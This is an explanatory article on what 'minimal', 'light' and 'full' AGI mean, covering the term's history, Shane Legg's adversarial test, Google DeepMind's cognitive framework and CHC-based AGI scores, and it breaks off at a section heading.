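# Minimal AGI and full AGI: what the terms mean and how to tell them apart

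## What do "minimal", "light" and "full" AGI mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, meaning tasks that require thinking and communicating but no physical skill. Researchers and companies disagree about which people it must match, on which tasks, and how consistently, and the term has come to cover two quite different standards. Minimal AGI, also called weak or light AGI, can do the intellectual things an ordinary person can do. Full AGI can match everything human minds have achieved, including developing new scientific theories. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a higher standard than either, and means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every domain.

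### Where the term came from

When the term AGI came into use, working AI systems did one thing each. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, played chess. Other systems read zip codes, flagged credit card fraud or filtered spam, examples that AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives in a 2026 essay on the term AGI. Researchers call these systems narrow AI. "Narrow" describes their range, not their skill, since Deep Blue played better chess than almost anyone alive.

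By the late 1990s, some computer scientists thought their colleagues had lost sight of AI's original goal, a broadly capable, humanlike machine. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, interviewed for Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), describes the term "AGI" as an attempt to get back to that goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, calls the term "a pejorative". In her view, it arbitrarily split the field into people doing meaningful work and people wasting their time on games, though some of the work on games later helped the whole field.

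Combining narrow systems does not obviously produce a general one. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with a hypothetical "Kludge AI" that bundles the best narrow programs of the day. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. People have a similar profile, since most of us are poor or middling at most things and unusually good at one or two. But the Kludge AI might still be unable to solve more or less arbitrary problems in unfamiliar surroundings or to apply what it learned in one domain to another, which are the two abilities MIRI means by "general".

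The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about arms races. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, feared that self-replicating factories would let rival states build weapons too fast for any treaty to contain, and he thought advanced AI alone could have the same effect. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it and replace a person in almost any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They need not resemble the brain or be conscious. He also doubted that such systems would stay at the human level for long, because a machine that reasons as well as a person would already have the advantages of never tiring, having instant access to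 databases and being copyable without twenty years of schooling.

As Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the term spread through a book, not through Gubrud's paper. Around 2002, Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". Its provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for him as a researcher and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel "didn't love it tremendously" but liked the alternatives less, and the book came out under that title in 2005. Someone pointed him to Gubrud only some years later.

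One of those alternatives was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using for much the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the people who had built Deep Blue. They also objected that philosophers already used "strong AI" for the claim, discussed by John Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel had reservations about "general" too, because no real system will ever be totally general, though some are more general than others.

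### An early definition by work

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test" for what he called human-level intelligence. He wanted it to replace the established Turing test, which a machine passes if judges who converse with it take it for a person. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs would have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. The Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage in which he also proposes measuring progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do.

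Nilsson then loosened the condition to require only the capability to automate the jobs, even if employers don't use it. He did so because actual automation depends on much besides the machine, and because many jobs will disappear for other reasons, as making buggy whips did.

In 2013 MIRI leaned towards this test as its own working definition. To run it, MIRI suggested listing economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each (for a truck driver, the written and driving tests for a commercial licence), and seeing how many the machine passes. MIRI ranked this as the hardest of four tests then in circulation. The easier three were fooling half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and enrolling at a university and earning a degree. MIRI conceded that the exams were a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass them for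 a long list of jobs. But it argued that many unusually skilled people could pass nearly all of them given a lifetime to train for each, and that a general intelligence with near-perfect memory and no need for sleep should train much faster.

That concession shows where the two standards differ. Doing one job as well as an ordinary worker is human-level performance, but no human has managed to do every job that well.

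### Why one word covers two standards

Much of the confusion comes from the word "human", because a phrase such as "any task a human can do" doesn't specify which human. If the standard is the best person at each task, the machine has to compose like a great composer and prove theorems like a great mathematician, which would make it more capable than any individual who has ever lived. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* calls this "an accidental sleight-of-hand". People present AGI as a human-level milestone, then declare it massively distant because current models fall short of a level that almost no humans reach.

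The early enthusiasts had little reason to separate the standards, because they expected machines to pass the human level and keep improving. "The human level is an arbitrary point," Goertzel told George Musser, whose article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) traces how the term's meaning has shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains in the article that many people who say AGI now mean what he would call ASI. Musser treats generality and level separately. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig considered only generality when they announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, since the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do.

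People have also raised the standard each time a machine has passed a test of human skill, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. After machines won at chess and Go, the new demands included doing doctoral-level mathematics, writing prizewinning fiction and making a fortune on the stock market. Commercial interest may have helped to keep the term AGI vague. Fortune (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term because it can't be measured, and that others think technology companies like it for that reason, since it is easy to claim progress towards an undefined milestone.

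None of this did much harm while every existing system was narrow, because the word only had to indicate a general direction. Toner compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but turns out to be a spread of separate points once you are inside it. By 2026 the best systems met some people's definitions and fell well short of others'. Three people in one conversation can now use the word to mean three different things: a chatbot with access to tools, an AI that could run civilisation without humans, and a conscious copy of the human brain. Toner would rather drop the term, but others have kept it and added an adjective such as "minimal", "light" or "full".

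### The adjectives

The term "minimal AGI" is Shane Legg's. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he used plain "AGI" for a machine that can do the sorts of cognitive things people can typically do. He gave nearly the same definition on Google DeepMind: The Podcast in December 2025, but added that he sometimes calls this "minimal AGI". The qualifier distinguishes it from full AGI, which covers the entire range of human cognition. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* gives developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies as examples of that range.

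"Weak AGI" is an older and looser term. An early use is a January 2020 question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, calls GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", arguing that it handles almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. "Weak AI" is an old synonym for narrow AI, so it means nearly the opposite of "weak AGI".

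"Light AGI" has no settled author or definition. It is best read as a casual name for roughly what Legg calls minimal AGI, and anyone who relies on the term should define it.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre gives one of the more explicit sets of grades in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*. He first objects that there is no such thing as "human level", because people differ enormously at any given kind of work and an AI's strengths need not match ours. He still uses the labels as convenient names for thresholds at which the effects on society change.

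| Grade | Standard of work | Independence | Aguirre's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AGI | Average human level, sometimes above it | Not stated | OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 |
| Partial AGI | Expert level at most tasks | Significant but limited | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some hard sciences |
| Full AGI | Expert level or beyond at roughly all intellectual tasks, with efficient learning | Autonomous | None |

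The examples are models from 2024 and early 2025, so they show where Aguirre drew his lines but are little help in placing newer systems. He likens weak AGI to a smart but limited temp worker. Partial AGI would do reliable technical work, with only an occasional dumb mistake. For full AGI, he suggests imagining the ten most competent people you know merged into one person who also speaks a hundred languages and never gets tired. He acknowledges that no human has that kind of intelligence; a large group of top experts would have it if someone could combine them.

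### Four choices in every definition

Behind the adjectives, anyone who defines AGI has to settle four matters, and many definitions settle some of them only by silence.

Definitions of AGI differ in their comparison group, the people whose performance sets the standard. Matuschak uses a well-educated teenager. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a well-educated adult. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, an overview by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, adopts expert level for its own purposes.

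The tasks used to define AGI have changed over time. Gubrud and Nilsson both included physical work. Mitchell says that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became clear that robots would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI then came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, requires all the cognitive capabilities humans have. METR's definition also covers long tasks, including complex projects that last for months.

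Many definitions also leave open how often a system must succeed before it "can" do a task. A system that closes a company's monthly accounts correctly nine times out of ten might or might not count as able to do bookkeeping. Aguirre is more specific than most, allowing his partial grade occasional mistakes but not frequent ones.

The last choice is how much human help the system may have. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, describes telling Anthropic's newest model to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than twenty minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and picked a service that tells equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments are about to fund. It then read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues. Mollick would have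 been impressed to get the plan from a team of his MBA students, but he stopped before the business went live because he worried that it would take people's money and give them nothing good in return. He does not know how well the system would handle sales and marketing, but he suspects that with a few hours of human work a week he could give the business a serious try. The system may well meet a definition of AGI that permits those few hours, but it probably does not meet one that requires it to run the business alone.

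These choices matter more because AI systems have a jagged profile: they are above human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easy. If AI improved evenly, from the level of a preschooler to a high-school student to a PhD graduate, it might meet all the definitions at about the same time. Because it doesn't, Toner expects large gaps between the dates at which AI meets one definition of AGI and the next. Mollick's article gives an example of this unevenness. He asked the same model to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering all 35 major works on the syllabus, annotated with Auden's own published remarks. Mollick thinks this would have taken people months, and he found no major errors when he checked it. But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a children's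 game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes, though only after Mollick complained.

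## What does Shane Legg's definition of minimal AGI require?

Shane Legg says an AI is a minimal AGI once it no longer fails at cognitive tasks in ways we would find "surprising" in a person. He gives this definition in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. It is mainly about the failures of AI systems with jagged profiles, which can finish work that would take people months but still fail at something most adults find easy.

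Legg's minimal AGI must be able to do the cognitive tasks that we would be surprised to see a person fail, such as looking at a photo of two cars and telling that the more distant one is bigger. It doesn't have to speak Finnish or prove theorems, since we aren't surprised when a colleague can't. Legg gave the car photo as an example of what AI systems still got wrong in December 2025. They also struggled to count the lines meeting at a point in a network diagram, and to keep learning over a long period, as anyone in a new job has to. They could already speak some 150 languages, which no person can, but under Legg's criterion that doesn't make up for failing at tasks like these. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing the weaknesses. Some needed more training data of the right kind, while continual learning might need a design change, such as a store of recent experiences that the system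 later trains into its underlying model.

### The three levels

Legg sets the minimum at typical human ability because a lower standard would include systems that can't do things we expect of people. A much higher standard would exclude many people, even though we already consider people generally intelligent.

Full AGI is a separate level because success at typical tasks doesn't show that a system can do everything a human mind can. Most people will never invent a theory of physics, so a system could match most people and still lack whatever allowed a few people to invent one.

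ASI begins somewhere beyond full AGI, but Legg says he can't tell exactly where. He told Fry that he had tried several times to define it and that every attempt had significant problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, offers another definition. It imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them on virtually any problem, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The definition limits the experts' technology because otherwise they could in principle build a superintelligence and let it do the work. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once human help no longer improves its results, but decided against it, partly because this might be a much stricter standard and partly because it invites people to conclude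 that humans would be obsolete.

Their labels differ slightly from the ones Legg used with Fry. They don't define a separate level for full AGI, and they would call a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks an early form of superintelligence.

### How the test would work

Legg's test starts with a standard suite of perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks on which typical human performance is known. The system has to reach that level on every task. This is much stricter than requiring an average score, which would let a system offset its weaknesses with its strengths. Legg dislikes tests built on a single achievement for a similar reason. When Fry mentioned a proposal that an AGI should be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million, Legg replied that a trading algorithm might be able to do that and nothing else, and that a lot of people would struggle to do it.

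If the system passes the suite, a team of people then spends a month or more looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. They can look inside the system and do whatever they like to it. The system fails if they find even one such task. If they have found nothing after a few months, Legg would accept that the system has reached minimal AGI for most practical purposes.

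This adversarial search is necessary because no test suite can cover everything people do. Legg made this point in 2023, when he described both parts of the test to Dwarkesh Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. A system can also do well on a test for the wrong reasons. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, points out that developers train their models on enormous and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so outsiders can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or had more or less seen it before. Searchers can write new tasks after the developers have finished the system. They can also follow up on suspected weaknesses. For example, if the system miscounts the lines in a diagram, they can try it on seating plans and family trees.

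One confirmed failure shows that a system doesn't meet the definition, but an unsuccessful search for failures is much weaker evidence that it does. Suppose the searchers picked 3,000 ordinary tasks at random and the system did them all correctly. A system that failed one such task in a thousand would have only about a 5% chance of doing this, so the tested system's failure rate is probably lower. Real searchers choose tasks they expect the system to fail. Finding no failures is then stronger evidence if they guessed well, but tells us little if the weakness is somewhere nobody thought to look. Legg conceded to Patel that such a gap might exist, but said that a gap nobody can find with some effort makes no practical difference. That seems reasonable after a search of several months, but less so if millions of people will go on to use the system in ways the searchers never tried.

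### Which failures would count?

Judges could disagree about whether a failure is "surprising". *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by the blogger zxsimon, describes a simple farming game in which the player either gathers resources each turn or builds a farm that will supply them later. The goal changes partway through. In one run, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, concluded "I must finish what I started", and kept building. People often continue with a failing project because of the effort they have already put in, so one judge might not find this surprising. Another might say that a person who had just spelled out the mistake would have stopped.

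Legg doesn't say how rare failures have to be, either. Taken literally, his rule that any failure is disqualifying would exclude nearly everything. A system that does each task correctly 99.9% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure, and no person would do it either. The sensible reading is that the system should fail no more often than people do. Testers can check this on the standard suite, where they have human results to compare with. It is harder to check on a task the searchers have just invented, because they only believe that people can typically do it. They would have to try the task on people before they could count it.

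Google DeepMind has since tried something similar on a small scale. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced a set of 544 easy questions in November 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), a typical question involves counting blocks or reading a sign, and each comes in four versions with different wording, objects or layout. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Whether that score would fail Legg's standard suite depends on how often people get the same questions wrong. Google DeepMind is also running a three-week public search for other tasks that leading models get wrong, with $50,000 in prizes, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). This resembles Legg's adversarial search, but it is shorter and participants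 can't look inside the companies' closed models.

Needing that kind of access is a problem for the full test too, because only the developer can grant it, and the developer may have a lot of money at stake in the result. Legg doesn't say who would choose the team or settle a dispute over whether a failure counts.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg again co-authored, sets out the most developed plan for a standard suite. Its framework draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science to divide human cognition into ten faculties. The first eight in the table are basic building blocks, and the last two combine several of them. The right-hand column marks the five faculties where Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, see the largest gap in existing tests.

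| Faculty | What it covers | Large gap in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions | Yes |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience, study or instruction | Yes |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | |
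| Metacognition | Knowing one's own limits and noticing one's own errors | Yes |
| Executive functions | Planning, resisting habits and switching between tasks | Yes |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains | |
| Social cognition | Interpreting other people and responding appropriately | Yes |

The evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should stay private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, because real-world work draws on knowledge that people usually develop through education and only fully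 have as adults. Finally, the testers work out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties, which gives a profile of ten separate scores.

A system below the median on even one faculty has a significant weakness, and Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten comes close to minimal AGI, though they don't use that label. Few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the real share must be higher, but it would still be a minority.

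The most demanding profile they describe is the 99th percentile on every faculty. This is still not full AGI in Legg's sense, because a sample of a few thousand adults is unlikely to include someone like Einstein. They acknowledge that no practical sample would capture the full range of human ability. They do not treat creativity as a separate faculty because it is hard to measure objectively, but they include some of the abilities behind it, such as generating a wide variety of ideas.

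Tools also complicate testing. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, since that is what people will use. But if a system can search the web during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory.

To fill the gaps in the table, Google DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes in March 2026 for new tests of those five faculties. The farming game was part of the entry that won the prize for executive functions. The entry is clever, but its eight game variants, with 100 scenarios each, had only five human testers, far from a representative sample. zxsimon also admits there is no reason to assume that a high score on the games would carry over to real work.

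### Learning an office procedure in a week

Could an AI system do what a new accounts clerk does in her first week? On Monday a colleague shows her how to enter suppliers' invoices and tells her that anything over £5,000 needs a manager's approval. On Wednesday the manager lowers the limit to £3,000 and asks her to hold one supplier's invoices until a credit note arrives. The note arrives on Friday. By then she works mostly alone and asks only about odd cases.

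With the cognitive framework, the testers would not run the week at all. They would test the abilities it depends on. Burnell and colleagues have a category for nearly all of them:

- learning by watching someone else, on Monday morning
- learning by practice, as she enters more invoices
- forgetting, which they count as an ability because she has to drop the £5,000 rule
- prospective memory, meaning remembering to act when a cue arises, such as the credit note
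- error monitoring, if she realises that she has just passed a £4,000 invoice without approval
- social cognition, in judging when to interrupt the manager

Suppose the system scores at the 60th percentile for learning, the 95th for memory and the 30th for metacognition. An employer could reasonably expect it to learn the procedure and then make mistakes without noticing them. But the memory score might mislead, because the framework counts both general knowledge and prospective memory as memory, and the simplest way to score a faculty is to combine all its tasks. A system that knows the tax rules of forty countries could get a very high memory score and still forget the credit note. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers have yet to establish how each faculty relates to performance in real work, and that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job.

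Legg's test could include the week as one task in the standard suite, with records of how new clerks usually do. If the system did as well as they do, the searchers would take over. They might look inside and find that it keeps notes in a file and rereads only the most recent pages each morning. They could then give it an unusually busy Thursday, so that the note about the supplier drops out of the pages it rereads and it does nothing when the credit note arrives on Friday. Without inside access, they might have needed weeks to find this failure. But clerks forget things on busy days too, so the searchers would have to give some people the same week. If one clerk in ten forgot the credit note and the system forgot it nine times in ten, few would dispute the failure. If the system forgot it twice in ten, the judges would have to decide whether the difference was large enough to count as a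 failure.

In *How to test for artificial general intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng proposes a test made up of several days of work at a computer rather than a battery of separate tasks. A judge would design the work, which might include a period of training. But the human who takes Ng's test is a skilled professional, a higher standard than Legg's typical person.

### Did Legg lower his own standard?

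In 2023, two years before the interview with Fry, Marcus accused Legg of lowering the bar for AGI. Legg had written on X that AGI meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and that some people now wanted a bar that most humans wouldn't pass. Marcus compared this to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. He argued that nobody would buy a calculator just because it multiplied long numbers better than the average person, since people are bad at that and we expect a calculator to be right every time.

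Marcus cites events from 2022 as evidence that the standard had dropped. He had proposed his own definition of AGI, an intelligence "flexible and general, with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and had asked Legg for his. He recalls no controversy at the time. He had also offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, with five criteria, two of which ordinary people couldn't meet without training. But the more ambitious definition and the bet were both Marcus's, and the lack of controversy doesn't mean that Legg had adopted either.

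Legg's earlier statements give the charge little support. When he suggested the term AGI, he was thinking of a field of study and didn't define it, which he told Fry was perhaps a mistake. The definition of his that people usually cite is from 2007, when he and Marcus Hutter described intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", as Benjamin Todd recounts in *Do we already have AGI?* They also turned it into a formula:

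Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a task and its rewards. V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The score is a weighted sum of the agent's results over every environment a computer could simulate. Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so simple environments count most. The formula doesn't refer to humans or include a passing score.

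Legg explained to Patel why he had moved on from the earlier measure. No computer can calculate K exactly, and its value depends on the programming language used for the descriptions, so changing the language changes how much each task counts. Since someone has to choose the language, he thought it most natural to favour the kinds of environment people live in and to use human intelligence as the reference point. His new standard has a pass mark, which the earlier scale lacked.

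Since 2023, Legg has kept the required level of performance at that of a typical person, but the share of tasks on which a system must reach it has varied. He wrote "virtually all" on X, told Patel that he would want to see no gaps, and told Fry that any failure was disqualifying. Genewein and colleagues require median human performance on only "most" cognitive tasks, so a system could meet their standard and still misjudge the cars. They probably didn't mean to lower the standard, since they say they don't need a precise threshold to discuss what comes after AGI.

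Marcus's complaint about reliability is stronger. Legg told Fry that he expects AI to be much more reliable by the time it reaches minimal AGI, but his definition doesn't require it to be more reliable than people are. A system that got long multiplication wrong as often as people do would not surprise anyone in Legg's sense. Legg can accept that because, for him, AGI marks the point in history when machines belong in roughly the same category as human minds. But Marcus wants a machine that does what people ask and declines what it can't do.

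## Who is the average human, and at which tasks?

Legg compares AI with a typical person, but what a typical person can do depends on whom you count and which task you set. On GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, people with a PhD in the subject score 65–74%, according to Uzwyshyn. Non-experts with full access to the web score 34%, not far above the 25% they would get by guessing. An AI system that scored 50% would be well above the non-experts but below the specialists.

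### How far the standard moves

Suppose the task is to translate a Japanese lease into English. The typical adult can't read Japanese, so a system could match typical adults on this task without being able to do it. Most well-educated adults can't read the lease either, though they could probably explain what an English one meant. The median professional translator would produce an accurate version, and the best legal translator might also notice an ambiguity that the lawyers had missed. In most specialised work, the biggest gap in skill is between educated adults and professionals, because people tend to enter occupations that suit them and then practise for years.

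If the standard is the median worker in each occupation, no single person meets it for more than one or two jobs. Humanity's Last Exam sets a similar standard, with 2,500 very difficult questions across more than 100 subjects and contributions from over 1,000 specialists. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, human experts score around 90%, but that is in their own fields, and nobody would score that high on the whole exam.

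Writers also disagree on what to call these standards. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI*, a commentator's running estimate of progress, uses "AGI" for a machine that performs at the level of the median human and "ASI" for one that matches experts in practically any field. Aguirre would call roughly the second machine full AGI.

Even the typical adult is hard to find. Researchers often take their human baselines from whoever is available, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online volunteers. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world population instead. On their scales, a question's level depends on the share of humanity that would answer it correctly:

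L = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share and B is the factor by which it shrinks from one level to the next. If B is 10, one person in 100 can answer a level-2 question. The original scales assumed that B was 10 for every ability, but the new estimates were about 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. With those estimates, about one person in 130 could answer a level-3 knowledge question, but only about one in 4,900 could answer a level-3 attention question. An AI system at level 3 on both would look evenly skilled, though its level of attention would be far rarer among people than its level of knowledge.

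These numbers are rough, because nobody has given the tests to a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues had language models estimate the world's results from those of the people who took the tests. To check the method, they gave the models one subgroup's results and had them estimate the full sample's. On a set of short reasoning tests, the estimates were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points. Those estimates had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroup's unadjusted results, so by that measure the models' adjustments made the estimates worse.

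### Being average at everything

Matching a group's median at everything is much harder than being an average member of the group, whichever group sets the standard. If ten abilities were unrelated, the share of people at or above the median in all of them would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Human abilities are correlated, though, as the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores. For ten equally correlated abilities, that implies a correlation of about 0.33 to 0.56 between any two, so 0.5 is a realistic figure.

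At 0.5 the answer is exact, provided scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). Write a person's score on ability i as

Xᵢ = (G + Eᵢ) / √2

where G is a general component shared by all ten abilities and Eᵢ is specific to one of them. G and the ten Es are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero, which makes the correlation between any two abilities 0.5. The person is above the median on ability i when Eᵢ is greater than −G. They are above it on all ten when −G is the smallest of the eleven numbers −G, E₁, …, E₁₀. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, −G follows the same curve as the others, and each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest. The share of people above the median on everything is therefore exactly 1 in 11.

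If the correlation between abilities were 0.33, about 1 person in 23 would be at or above the median in all ten. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be about 1 in 9. So around nine people in ten are below the median in at least one ability, and a system that is exactly average in all ten has broader abilities than they do.

The same argument gives a share of 1 in n + 1 for n abilities, or 1 in 3,001 for a suite of 3,000 tasks like the one Legg has in mind. The real share would probably be lower, since results on single tasks usually correlate more weakly than broad abilities do. "Typical" in Legg's definition describes the level required on each task, and hardly anyone reaches that level on all of them.

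### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* is the most detailed attempt to score AI against a human comparison group, and it uses a well-educated adult as the standard. Its 33 authors include Marcus, who accused Legg of lowering the bar.

The test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which draws together about a century of research on how people's test scores vary. Psychologists gave people many different mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find sets of tests on which the same people do well. The resulting theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction or scanning a picture for a detail, at the bottom. Almost all major IQ tests now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

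Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten domains from the broad abilities and gave each 10% of the total score. A system that does all the tasks scores 100%, which they count as AGI. They left out physical skills and specialised professional know-how because they wanted to measure human-level AI rather than AI that could run an economy. The table shows how many points out of ten each model earned.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
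|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in subjects from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
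| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

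The totals are now out of date, but the *A Definition of AGI* website still lists only these two models. In September 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) still used GPT-5's scores to represent the best AI available.

Some of the gaps have clearly narrowed since. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, thought that GPT-5 lost its reasoning points mainly on visual puzzles, probably because it had trouble seeing them. Top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when the same puzzles were described in words. The strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, and later models have scored far higher. We can't calculate a new total from these results, but they make 57% a poor guide to the models of December 2026.

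The pass mark is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested areas. Their sample questions ask for the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Plenty of graduates would miss at least one. Hendrycks and colleagues say they aren't describing a superhuman combination of everything educated people know. That is fair for each ability separately, but few graduates would be strong in all ten domains, because the calculation about medians applies to them too.

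### Ninety per cent with no memory

A system with perfect scores in nine domains and zero for long-term memory storage gets a total score of 90%. It could learn an office's invoice procedure on Monday but would forget it by Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves compare this condition to amnesia, warn that the total can hide such a failure, and recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside it.

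But people quote total scores, and a model can have a very high total and still have a serious weakness. Khoja, one of the 33 authors, gave a 50% chance that a publicly available model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. A model could do that while missing nearly half its memory points. Khoja and Hiscott say that a system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link, which is a reason to look at the lowest score rather than the average.

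Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average, the generalised mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. It becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) when p is 0, and the harmonic mean when p is −1. A system with nine perfect scores and 10% for memory has an ordinary average of 91%, a geometric mean of 79% and a harmonic mean of 53%. If its memory score were zero, its geometric and harmonic means would also be zero.

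Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 drops from 58%, its total in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%. The method exposes uneven profiles, but it is unstable when a score is near zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny positive number and got 16%. Using 1% instead would have given about 39%, and probably no memory test is precise enough to justify one figure over the other. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, but this is weak support for the method because those puzzles don't test long-term memory.

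### Do human tests work on machines?

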